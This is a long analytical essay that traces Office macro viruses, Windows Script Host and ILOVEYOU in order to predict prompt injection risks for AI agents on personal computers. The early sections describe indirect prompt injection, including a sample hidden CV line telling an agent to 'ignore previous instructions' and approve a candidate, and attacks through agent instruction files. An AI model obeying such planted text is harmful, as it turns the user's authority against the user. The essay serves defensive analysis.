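# What the history of desktop automation exploits predicts for AI agents on personal computers

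## How an automation feature becomes a way to infect computers

An automation feature is a part of an operating system or program that carries out a series of actions without the user performing each one. For example, a spreadsheet program can fill in a monthly report, and an operating system can start the installer on a disc as soon as the disc is inserted. Since the mid-1990s, Microsoft, Adobe, Oracle, Apple and others have shipped automation features that a document, disk, e-mail or web page could trigger. Attackers have used many of them to spread malware, which is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. This history is relevant to AI agents, which are newer programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer to fulfill a request in ordinary language.

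When someone opened a Word document received by e-mail in 1995, Word displayed the text and also ran any macro (a small program stored inside an office document) named AutoOpen that the file contained. Sarah Gordon pointed out in *What a (Winword.)Concept* (Virus Bulletin, September 1995) that Word did this by default, without asking or alerting the user, who saw only a document opening.

Suppose a recruiter in 2026 asks an AI agent to choose candidates to interview from a folder of CVs. One CV contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate, an example from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. If the software can only score CVs, following the hidden text does little more than get the candidate an interview. An agent on a personal computer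 can also move files and run programs. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for Windows users, lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results of malicious text in a document.

### Four conditions

Both documents depend on the same conditions. The content comes from a stranger, and the software treats part of it as instructions and runs them with the user's authority, either by default or after one click.

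Documents suited attackers because people shared them far more freely than programs. *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, rated the danger high for this reason and because most users did not scan documents for viruses. They had had little reason to. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* (September 1995) reported that viruses had until then needed program files to attach themselves to. An AI agent takes in even more material from strangers, since reading web pages, mail and shared files is much of what people want it for.

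Word documents could hold instructions because Word could store programs, called macros, alongside the text, written in its own language, WordBasic. (Strictly, only Word templates could hold macros, but CIAC noted that anyone could rename a template to pass for a document.) An attack on an AI agent needs no programming language because its instructions are written in ordinary sentences.

A program's authority is whatever the computer will let it do. In 1995, Word let a macro delete files and permanently change how Word worked. Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, have broader authority. One such agent, Claude Code, can run any command its user could run, according to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*. By default, the current version doesn't ask the user about most actions. Separate software reviews them and blocks the risky ones.

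Word ran automatic macros by default, and CIAC found them difficult to turn off. The method given in Word's own help pages did not work. A user could instead hold down the Shift key while opening each document, or run the DisableAutoMacros command from inside a macro, but probably very few people did either. Defaults matter at scale because most users never change them, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out.

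A macro language was not enough by itself to make viruses a problem. The older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 had macros, and someone had shown long before that a Lotus macro could copy itself from file to file, yet viruses never became a problem for it. Virus Bulletin (1999) attributed this to the simplicity of the language. Lotus macros could reach files only through the menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen. CIAC instead emphasized macros that run in response to an event, such as the opening of a file, without a command from the user.

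OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* gives a shorter version of the same reasoning. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The attack fails if either is missing. Turning the feature off by default is a weaker remedy, because anyone who turns it back on is exposed again, but it protects the many people who never change the setting.

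### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could also choose the file where it wrote debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer entered the billing file's name for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with its output.

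Hardy traced the loss to the two sources of the compiler's authority. It had one permission from Tymshare, for the statistics, and another from the customer, for the output, and it had no means of stating which of them it was using when it asked to open a file. The obvious repairs are poor ones. A compiler that refuses every file in the directory will sometimes refuse a person with proper access to it. A compiler with a built-in list of sensitive files needs a new list whenever someone adds a file. Nor was there a faulty line of code to correct: the code was right when its author wrote it, and it became wrong on the day Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. (Something similar arguably happened to AutoOpen, a reasonable convenience while documents came from colleagues and a poor one once they came from anybody with an e-mail account.)

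Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the customer never had one.

Macros fit the confused deputy pattern only loosely. Word is the deputy, and the document's author borrows the user's authority through it. But a macro's author supplies a whole program, whereas Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name. This is closer to a Trojan horse, a hostile program that receives the authority of whoever runs it. Hardy treated Trojan horses as a companion problem. An AI agent can go wrong in either way. A stranger's text may change one detail of the user's task, such as the address for a reply, or give the agent a different task.

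### How an agent reads and acts

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the short definition that the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on. A tool here is any operation that the model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

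1. The program assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will receive. It includes standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer.

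In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software to newcomers. The model requests a command that prints the README, and the program adds the file's contents to the prompt after the user's request. If a stranger wrote the README, the prompt now contains the stranger's sentences as well as the user's. Each new query repeats the conversation so far, so a sentence added at the second step is still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the program has condensed the history to save space.

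The model's next tool call depends on what the last tool returned. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Nobody could have written that sequence in advance, because the error messages determine which files matter. An attacker can exploit this dependence because whoever writes the text the agent reads at one step has some influence over what it does at the next.

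When a coding agent starts, it reads an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and treats it as guidance from its user. If the user downloaded the project, a stranger may have written the file. Of everything an agent reads, this file is the most similar to AutoOpen.

Agents that operate the screen go through the same cycle with pictures. The program takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, and clicks at the coordinates the model returns. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, observe that a click at (450, 320) has no meaning without the screenshot, so a permission system that receives only the command cannot judge it. They extend Hardy's term to cases where the model mistakes one button for another and the agent clicks the wrong one. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can alter the screenshot can also cause it.

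### Prompt injection, and why mixing instructions with data matters

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and some writers use it more broadly. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also counts attacks that a system's own user types in, and calls attacks through outside material "indirect prompt injection". On a personal computer the user is normally the victim, so the indirect kind is the one that matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the narrower sense, in which the attacker is a third party, and classes the attack as social engineering, like a phishing e-mail. Microsoft calls the indirect kind cross-prompt injection, or XPIA.

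The underlying problem is an old one in computing. A program follows instructions to process data, and trouble starts when an attacker can supply data that the program treats as instructions. In SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s, a visitor to a website types a fragment of a database command into a form, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text cannot become part of the command. Operating systems apply a comparable safeguard to memory by marking each region as writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run bytes that an attacker has written there. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers found ways round this safeguard, but still count it among the foundations of modern security.

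Macros are an easier case of this problem because Word can distinguish a macro from the text, even though both are in the same file. In 1996 a user could already list a document's macros in a Word dialog without running them, and a free Microsoft tool would report whether a document contained any. Microsoft could therefore, in principle, block a stranger's macros and still show the text.

Language models have no such dividing line. Data and instructions reach the model through one channel, as NIST puts it, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers do add labels. Codex, for example, gives each item in its initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). But how much a label counts depends on the model's training, and the label itself does not block anything. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine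 a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and point out that attackers can exploit the other 1%.

David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI takes a similar view of its own browser and thinks some of these attacks will probably persist. Although neither view holds that attacks can be ruled out, better training may still make successful ones rare.

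A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on what it finds. An office worker can usually do without the macros in a stranger's document, but an agent that disregarded everything it read would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent whose user wants a summary of one entry in a project's list of issues. The agent sees that the entry depends on another and summarises both, which gives the user a better answer. A tool's documentation also has to influence the agent, or the agent could not use the tool. They compare this with web pages that load scripts as they run, and suggest that the harmful cases differ from the useful ones in where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

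### Five dates

Five dates make it possible to set one automation feature beside another:

- feature shipped: the vendor released the feature to the public
- first public abuse: an attack that used the feature spread among people who had not agreed to a test
- first optional protection: users could get a patch or setting that helps only those who find it and turn it on
- default change: the vendor made the safer setting apply to ordinary users who did nothing
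- measured effect: someone published figures on what the default change did to attacks

How long protection against Word macro viruses took depends mainly on which protection is counted. The starting date matters little, because Joel McNamara, a researcher, wrote a demonstration virus in December 1994, and the first virus to spread among the public appeared well under a year later, in the summer of 1995. On 6 September 1995, The Christian Science Monitor reported that Microsoft expected to release a fix, at least a temporary one, that same week. Optional protection therefore came within weeks of the first public virus. Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default in 2022, about 27 years after that virus appeared.

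Weeks and years are both fair measures of how long Microsoft took to respond, because its early protection was incomplete. According to CIAC's advice of February 1996, the best protection then available was a template that users had to get from Microsoft and install themselves. The original version recognised only one virus, and Word still ran automatic macros for anyone who didn't know about the template.

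Counting the delay from the day the feature shipped gives a still longer figure, which covers the whole period in which an attack was possible, including any years in which nobody tried. Counting from first abuse better shows how a vendor responded to visible harm. Vendors can also change defaults in steps. A vendor may put the safer setting into a new version and send it to existing machines only later, or may start with a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before it happens, and block the action outright years later. A feature that ships with the safer setting already on, as PowerShell did, has no delay to count.

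The effects of a change to a default setting are harder to date than the vendor's decision to make it. If attacks through one feature fall after the change, attackers may have given up or moved to another method (substitution). Distinguishing between the two requires figures for all attacks as well as for attacks through that feature.

AI agents add another problem because the delay in their case has not ended, so only its minimum length can be known. Prompt injection was named in 2022, so the longest delay anyone could have recorded for it by December 2026, counting from the naming, was a little over four years.

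## Macros in Microsoft Office, 1995 to 2022

Microsoft changed the default treatment of macros at least four times between 1997 and 2022, but protection did not tighten steadily on the way to the 2022 block. The 2007 change made it easier for a user to run a stranger's macro.

Macros survived because companies depended on them. They reformat reports, run calculations and fill in documents, and some business systems routinely send out files containing them. In the talk *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, Lagadec (2019), a security engineer at the European Space Agency, accepted that macros "cannot go away". (VBA, or Visual Basic for Applications, replaced WordBasic in Office 97.) He pointed out that most legitimate macros only alter the file they are in, whereas malware needs to run system commands or call Windows code. He suggested that Microsoft let macros use the first group of functions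 freely and require a signature or extra permission for the second. Microsoft's defences have mostly applied to the whole document instead, so a user who wants a macro to add up a column must also allow it to download a program.

### How a macro copied itself from file to file

Word keeps macros meant for all documents in a global template, which in the 1990s was a file called NORMAL.DOT, and loads that template whenever it starts. McNamara's *Document Macro Viruses*, dated December 1994, explains how his demonstration virus used it:

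1. A user closes an infected document. Word runs the macro named AutoClose inside it, because AutoClose is one of five names that Word reserved for macros tied to an event. (The others ran when the user started Word, quit it, or created or opened a document.)
2. The macro looks for an AutoClose macro in NORMAL.DOT and, if there is none, copies itself there.
3. From then on it runs whenever the user closes any document. Since only templates could hold macros, it saves the document in template format under its old name and then copies itself in.
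4. The user passes the document to someone else, and the process starts again on that person's computer.

McNamara's macro announced each step in a message box and did no damage. A silent version would have given users few signs of infection. Word might ask whether to save changes to a document that nobody had edited, and the Save As command would try to put the file among the templates. Virus scanners of the time did not look for macros. Ducklin wrote in *That didn't last!*, a 2022 article for the security company Sophos, that once someone had opened an infected document, every document they opened or created afterwards could carry the virus to colleagues and customers.

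McNamara also proposed that software makers add a dialog box, on by default, that asked the user before an automatic macro ran. He thought this would be very simple to write. Automatic macros were already old, since the Shift-key method of suppressing them worked in every version of Word for Windows from 1.0, which Microsoft released in 1989. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), McNamara kept his discovery to himself until somebody else made it too.

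### Concept and Melissa

An unknown author released the Concept virus in the summer of 1995. The first time a victim opened an infected document, Word showed a dialog box with only the number 1 and a button, according to Indiana University's *In Microsoft Word, what is the Prank macro or Concept virus?*. Concept did not change the text of documents, and in place of harmful code its author had put a remark that this was enough to prove the point. Microsoft called it a "prank macro", and Ducklin complains that the company avoided the word "virus".

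Even so, Concept spread quickly. The US National Computer Security Association (NCSA, 1997) surveyed 300 organisations with a total of about 729,000 desktop computers. It counted 13,662 Concept incidents in the second half of 1996 and 10,750 in the first two months of 1997, so the monthly rate more than doubled.

Check Point Research repeats a report that Concept accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997. This may be a garbled version of the NCSA survey, which found that Concept had infected 49% of the sites. That is a different measure, because a company with one infected computer counts as an infected site. The claim about infections could still be true, since *Big Macro Attack* (Roll, 1997) cites the same survey as showing that macro viruses of every kind made up 80% of virus attacks on the companies questioned. By September 1999 there were about 5,000 macro viruses (Muttik,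 *Macro Viruses*, 1999).

Melissa, which struck companies on Friday 26 March 1999, could email itself to new victims, whereas Concept spread only when a user shared a document. Melissa's author had posted a Word document to a newsgroup called alt.sex, with what looked like a list of passwords for pornographic sites. When someone opened it, the macro mailed the document to the first 50 entries in that person's address book. *Special case* (1999), an excerpt from an annual survey of computer viruses, explains that those entries could reach far more than 50 people because several mail programs listed group addresses first. The traffic brought networks to a halt. Check Point Research gives the reported damage as $1.1 billion and the author's sentence as 20 months in prison. Microsoft later added restrictions to its mail program, Outlook, that stopped documents from mailing themselves this way.

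### What the user saw, 1997 to 2016

Word 97 displayed a dialog box whenever someone opened a document containing macros. It warned that "some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer" and offered two buttons, Enable Macros and Disable Macros. Users who were not sure of the source were to choose the second. Microsoft's *No Macro Warning Opening File in Template Folder* confirms that the warning was on by default, so roughly two years after McNamara proposed such a dialog, Word had one. (A built-in warning seems to have arrived slightly earlier, in an update to Word 95 called 7.0a, judging by Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses*.)

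Word trusted anything in the user's template folder and opened it without showing the warning. The global template, NORMAL.DOT, was normally in that folder, so a virus that had already infected the template needed no further permission. Muttik noted that Office 97 could also warn about a file that had no macros left in it, if the empty storage space for them remained. People who see warnings for harmless files learn to click through them, a habit now known as warning fatigue.

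In Office 2000, Microsoft stopped asking most Word users whether to run unsigned macros. A white paper published the month Melissa appeared described three security levels (Microsoft, 1999). At Low, Office ran every macro without a warning. At Medium, it asked the user, much as Word 97 had. At High, it ran only macros with a digital signature from a source the user had chosen to trust. A signature shows who signed the macro and whether anyone has altered it since. If a document contained an unsigned macro, Office at High opened the document and silently disabled the macro. If the macro was signed by someone unfamiliar, Office displayed the signer's certificate and kept the Enable Macros button grey until the user ticked a box to trust everything from that source.

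Word 2000 came with its macro security set to High. Microsoft explained that users carelessly clicked Enable Macros when they saw the older warning, and that Word had more macro viruses than its other programs. It hoped people would come to expect a signature on every legitimate macro. Later versions extended the High setting to the rest of Office, according to the University of Houston's *How do I disable Macros in Microsoft Office?*.

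This was already a default change, about four years after Concept. In one respect it was stricter than the 2022 block, because it applied to unsigned macros from any source, not just the internet. But it protected only people who had bought the new version, and Lagadec estimates that a change in Office used to take two or three years to reach everyone. The protection also depended on Word detecting the macro. Microsoft's *Malformed Word Document Could Enable Macro to Run Automatically* (2001) describes a flaw that let a specially edited document pass Word's check with a working macro inside. Once running, such a macro could turn off the protection for every later document.

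Microsoft loosened the default in Office 2007. Many administrators had chosen a setting that made users answer a question about macros before they could see the document. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* acknowledges that most users dismissed the question to get on with their work, whether the file was risky or safe. One of the new design principles was to avoid asking questions that users might not be able to answer. Office 2007 therefore opened the document at once with its macros disabled and displayed a notice, the Message Bar, across the top. Users could ignore the bar or, if they needed the macros, click it, read an explanation of the risk and enable them.

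The new default was probably an improvement for people on the Medium setting, since doing nothing was now the safe choice. It was a step back for people on High because, as Microsoft said, users previously had no option to enable an unsigned macro and now had one. Microsoft's table of equivalent settings matches the new default to the old Medium level.

Office 2010 added Protected View, which opens files from the internet as read-only in a sandbox, an environment with little access to the rest of the computer. Macros do not run there. To run them, the user had to click Enable Editing on a yellow bar, which took the document out of the sandbox, and then Enable Content on a second bar. Protected View therefore added only one click to the steps for running macros, but it was a strong defence against documents that exploited flaws in Word itself, because these needed no click.

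By 2016 Microsoft had concluded that people would keep clicking to enable macros, so it introduced a setting that let administrators block them in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. At the time, 98% of the Office-targeted threats that Microsoft detected in its business mail service used macros. Microsoft illustrated the setting with an invented employee, James, who follows a document's instructions and leaves Protected View. He then sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, with no button to enable them.

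The 2016 protection was an optional setting. A company with an IT department could switch it on for all its users. Ducklin points out in *Office macro security* that home users and small firms had to find it in a policy editor or change the Windows registry by hand.

### Why macro malware declined, and why it came back

Macro viruses became steadily rarer after 2001. Szappanos, who worked at Sophos, wrote in *VBA is not dead!* (2014) that macro malware had been practically extinct for five years, and credited the improvements in Office. Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) also attributes the disappearance to Microsoft's decision to disable macros by default. The dates fit this explanation, since allowing two or three years for people to upgrade to Word 2000, which had a strict default, leads to 2001 or 2002.

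Check Point Research puts more weight on money. Around 2000, computer crime changed from a hobby into a business, and criminals wanted to record keystrokes and steal card numbers, which Check Point Research says VBA could not do. That claim is too strong, because macros have been able to call any Windows library since 1997, as Lagadec points out, and malware can be written entirely in VBA. But criminals may well have found other languages more convenient. Check Point Research also says Protected View completed the decline, though the feature arrived about nine years after the decline began. Ducklin adds that Microsoft contributed by making it harder for macros to copy themselves out of templates, which hurt viruses but did not stop a criminal from preparing a document and mailing it to each victim separately.

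Malicious macros returned in 2014. From late January, Szappanos saw a new family of malicious Word documents, with at least 75 variants within months. None copied itself. The macro was a short program that downloaded the real malware and ran it, so the limits of VBA no longer mattered. In Sophos's reports of infected documents for March and April, these downloaders ranked third, behind documents that exploited two well-known flaws in Office. Chantry (2014), also of Sophos, reported that the share of document malware using macros then rose from about 6% in June to 28% in July.

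Office still disabled the macros when the document opened, so the attackers asked the user to enable them. One document contained a blurred transaction report, instructions for making it readable, and an arrow pointing to the place to click. Others described their contents as confidential. A few gave no reason, and the attackers apparently relied on curiosity. Szappanos advised that no document needs macros to display its text, so a request to enable them is probably an attack.

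The Message Bar had made such lures easier. In Word 97, users had to answer the macro warning before they could read anything the attacker had written. From 2007 the document appeared first, so the attacker could use the page to persuade them to click the button just above it. Lagadec's history of macros places the single Enable Content button, offered after the user has seen the document, immediately before their return. The Message Bar cannot be the whole explanation, because it was already seven years old by 2014. Check Point Research adds that people had by then learned not to run programs that arrived by e-mail, and that Office flaws were either patched on many computers or too expensive for ordinary criminals to buy. Persuading users to enable macros was cheap by comparison, and no patch could rule it out.

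According to Lagadec, the banking Trojan Emotet was still sending hundreds of thousands of e-mails with macros each day at the end of 2019. He also lists macros as the entry point for the attacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2015 Check Point Research began collecting documents that asked users to enable macros, and it gathered hundreds of thousands. Its software read the text in the images in these documents, so attackers began distorting the images just enough to defeat the software while keeping them legible to people.

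### The block of 2022

Microsoft restricted Excel 4.0 macros first. These macros, also called XLM macros, were written in an older language that Excel still supported alongside VBA. They carried similar risks, and Lagadec had warned that files in SLK, an old format that could contain them, did not open in Protected View. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable XLM macros by default, and the restriction took effect in January 2022, according to Neowin's *Microsoft strangely backtracks on decision to block Office macros by default*.

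On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block VBA macros by default in files from the internet. Estimates of the problem at the time differ because each source counted different things. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which found that 82% of incidents likely to lead to ransomware began with a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file. Netskope, another security company, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, estimated that macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware entry.

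Before the change, a user who opened a downloaded file with macros saw a security warning and could run the macros by clicking Enable Content. The new warning was a red bar whose only button, Learn More, opened an article about the dangers of macros. To run them anyway, the user had to save the file, open its Properties window in Windows and tick a box marked Unblock. Microsoft expected this to protect more people, including home users. Check Point Research had argued for something similar since 2019, reasoning that a teenager with free antivirus software and no IT department had nobody else to protect her.

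| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block |
| 12 April 2022 | Rollout begins for users of preview versions |
| 6 June 2022 | Original rollout date for the standard update channel |
| Early July 2022 | Microsoft withdraws the block |
| 20 July 2022 | Microsoft announces that it is resuming |
| 27 July 2022 | Rollout to the standard channel begins again |
| 11 October 2022 | Companies on monthly updates receive it |
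| 10 January 2023 | Companies on half-yearly updates receive it |

Microsoft withdrew its block on Office macros without notice. A customer named Vince Hardwick could not reproduce the new warning and asked why in the comments under Microsoft's February announcement. A Microsoft representative replied that a rollback had begun because of feedback, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns*. The company then said the withdrawal was temporary and promised changes to make the block easier to use.

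Customers had several complaints. Hardwick's firm had rushed to buy a certificate to sign its macros, and he was angry that Microsoft reversed the change just after he had paid. Another commenter welcomed the reversal, saying that small and medium-sized businesses were "going to implode" if Microsoft went ahead, because they had no large teams to manage such things. Some users could not find the Unblock box, according to a BleepingComputer report quoted by KrebsOnSecurity. Ducklin describes companies that treated shared files on cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive, as internal. Windows often treated those files as external, so Office blocked their macros.

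Hardwick's trouble also shows how far signing had fallen short of Microsoft's hopes. Twenty-three years after the Office 2000 white paper, a firm that supplied macros to customers was only just getting a certificate.

Security specialists condemned the reversal. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a terrible idea and said she had lost count of the campaigns against civil society that used macros. Not everyone who wrote macros opposed the block. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), by a developer who works with them, called the policy sound and suggested that the anger had surprised Microsoft.

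When Microsoft resumed the rollout after a pause of a few weeks, it announced clearer documentation on what to do about files on SharePoint or a network drive. The block itself seems to have changed little, if at all. The lasting default change dates from 27 July 2022 and covered only Windows. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* excludes Office on Macs, phones and the web, and records that Project, the company's planning software, received the change only in August 2024.

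### How Office decides that a file came from the internet

Office's macro block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. A browser or mail program normally triggers this when it saves a file. The label is a short record named Zone.Identifier, stored with the file but outside its visible contents. It holds a number, which is 3 for the internet and 2 for a site that the user or administrator has listed as trusted. By default, Office blocks macros in files marked 3 but not in files marked 2. Ticking Unblock deletes the label.

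Before it blocks a labelled file, the Microsoft 365 version of Office looks for a reason not to:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If a trusted publisher has signed them, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in that same file before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

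The fourth check meant that companies did not have to approve old files again, but also that anyone already tricked into enabling a malicious document stayed exposed to it.

A missing label is a bigger problem, because Office then shows the older warning, which has an Enable Content button. Windows can attach the label only on disks formatted with NTFS, so a file on a memory stick in the older FAT32 format has none. Files synchronised by OneDrive also lack the label, as do SharePoint documents opened with the Open in Desktop App command. Whether Office blocks a document's macros can therefore depend on how the document reached the computer. This explains some of the customers' confusion, since Office could block the macros in a colleague's spreadsheet downloaded through a browser but still offer the Enable Content button for a stranger's file in a synchronised folder.

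Attackers were most interested in container files, which hold other files. These include ZIP and RAR archives and ISO files, which are images of a whole disc. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* explains that when someone downloaded an ISO file in 2022, Windows labelled the container but not the document inside. Office therefore showed the button for enabling macros again, though the victim still had to click it. A container could also hold malware that didn't need an Office document.

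### What attackers used instead

Proofpoint, an e-mail security company, produced the best-known figures on the effect of the change. Its researchers counted the types of file attackers used in the e-mail campaigns they had analysed by hand between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66%, while those with container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. (A shortcut, or LNK file, is an icon that opens a program, and an attacker can make it run a command.) Campaigns with shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%.

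The 1,675% rise may be less dramatic than it sounds. It means nearly 18 times as many campaigns, which would be 71 if there had been 4 at the start and 710 if there had been 40. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks had begun to use shortcuts since February 2022, so the rise was not due to a single group. However, a jump in Excel 4.0 macros in March 2022 was probably due to one group, the one behind Emotet.

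Proofpoint's percentages for the fall in macro campaigns and the rise in container and shortcut campaigns don't show whether attackers replaced all the macro campaigns they gave up. The rise would offset the fall only if there were at least 38 container and shortcut campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns in October 2021. Some of the rise may also be macros arriving by another route, since containers could carry macro documents. Proofpoint also counted campaigns rather than infected computers, so a campaign counted the same even if the criminal had switched to a less effective method.

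The timing also means that Proofpoint's figures mostly show the effect of an announcement rather than of the block itself. The block did not reach the standard version of Office until June 2022, the last month in the data, and Microsoft withdrew it in July. Most of the fall therefore happened while VBA macros from the internet still worked on most computers with one click. Attackers may have been preparing for a change they had read about, and the restriction on Excel 4.0 macros had already been in force since January. Proofpoint's interpretation, that attackers were responding to Microsoft's announcements, is reasonable. It considered this one of the largest shifts in e-mail threats in recent history.

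Attackers continued to switch file types after the macro block was in place. In early 2023 they began using files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. They attached a script to a OneNote page and covered it with a picture of a button, so that double-clicking the button ran the script. The macro block had no effect because the files contained no macros. Microsoft began to block dangerous types of attachment in OneNote that spring, within months of the abuse becoming common, which was much faster than its response to macros.

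App Installer links are a less clear case. These links (which begin with ms-appinstaller) let a web page start an installation in a window that looked more official than an ordinary download. Ducklin recounts in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* that Microsoft turned the feature off in February 2022, within days of announcing the macro block. Criminals had therefore found App Installer before they had any reason to expect the macro block, so their first use of it cannot have been a response. The links later worked again, criminals returned to them, and Microsoft disabled them by default a second time in December 2023.

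More recent figures suggest that macros are now a minor method, though none is specific to macros. BetaNews' *Almost a quarter of HTML email attachments are malicious* covers a report from around 2025 by Barracuda, another e-mail security company. More than three quarters of the malicious files Barracuda detected were HTML files, which open as web pages, so all other file types, including Office documents, made up less than a quarter. In a quarterly report covered by SecurityBrief UK, 84% of e-mails that spread malware used a link instead of an attached file.

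## Scripts in e-mail and web pages: Windows Script Host, Outlook and ActiveX

A macro needs an Office document to carry it. In the second half of the 1990s, Microsoft also let people run a script (a short program stored as plain text) directly from Windows, control its mail program from other software, and install programs from a web page.

Windows Script Host, which came with Windows 98, runs a script file when someone double-clicks it. Many of these files used VBScript, which is related to the Office macro language and first appeared in 1996, according to Microsoft's *VBScript deprecation in Windows 11*. Before Windows Script Host, Windows users relied on batch files, which are lists of typed commands and can do little except start other programs. The new scripts could do anything their user could do, and administrators used them to connect network drives when employees logged on, set up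 printers and install software.

Outlook's programming interface let other software read the address book and send mail. Until the summer of 2000, Outlook allowed both without asking the user. An accounting program could use the interface to send invoices, and a handheld organiser could use it to copy its owner's contacts.

With ActiveX, a web page could install a control, a component that adds a feature the browser lacks, such as a video player. Controls were native code, which the processor runs directly, and ran outside any sandbox. Internet Explorer relied on digital signatures for protection. It showed the user who had signed the control, and once the user accepted, the control ran with the user's full authority.

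All of this depended on the Component Object Model (COM), the Windows system that lets one program use the functions of another. A script names the component it wants, such as Outlook or the part of Windows that reads and writes files, and Windows starts it. By default, Internet Explorer let scripts in a page on the internet use only components whose makers had marked them as safe for scripts. Windows Script Host had no such limit, so a script that could do little harm in a web page could overwrite files or send mail if someone saved it to disk and double-clicked it.

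The limit in the browser also depended on component makers marking their work correctly. In 1999 Microsoft had to patch one of its own components, Scriptlet.TypeLib, which it had marked as safe although it could write files to the disk. An e-mail formatted as a web page could use it to put a script in the Windows startup folder. BubbleBoy, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself to other computers), did this in November 1999, and the victim only had to open the message. A similar worm, Kak, then spread widely through Outlook Express, the mail program included with Windows, although the patch had been available since August.

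### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU did not need a mistake of that kind. On 4 May 2000, Levy (2000), in *ILOVEYOU worm*, told readers of the security mailing list Bugtraq that he would not normally have covered it there, because it "exploits no new flaws". It worked as follows:

1. The victim receives an e-mail, usually from someone they know, with an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows hid the endings of familiar file types by default. The University of Queensland (2000) warned that ".vbs" might not be visible, in which case the attachment looked like a text file.
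2. The victim double-clicks the attachment, and Windows Script Host runs it.
3. The script copies itself into the Windows folders and adds registry entries that start it again whenever the computer restarts.
4. It uses Outlook to send a copy of itself to every entry in every address book.
5. It searches the computer's disks, and any network drives, for pictures and certain other files, and replaces them with copies of itself. A colleague who opens one of these files on a shared drive starts the worm again.

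The worm could also spread through Internet Relay Chat, an early system of online chat rooms. According to CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinated responses to such incidents, the worm set up a popular chat program to send a web page containing the worm to anyone who joined the victim's channel. Internet Explorer asked permission before letting this page use the components it needed, so the page told readers to click Yes to see it, much as criminals later told people to enable macros.

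ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa had a year earlier. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), testimony to the US Senate from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, attributes this to its arrival during the working week and to its mailing itself to everyone in the user's address books, not just the first 50 entries. Many agencies tried to filter out messages containing "ILOVEYOU", and some also blocked warnings that named the worm. The filters did not stop variants with other subject lines, such as "Joke" or "Mother's Day". The Defense Department identified at least 14 versions.

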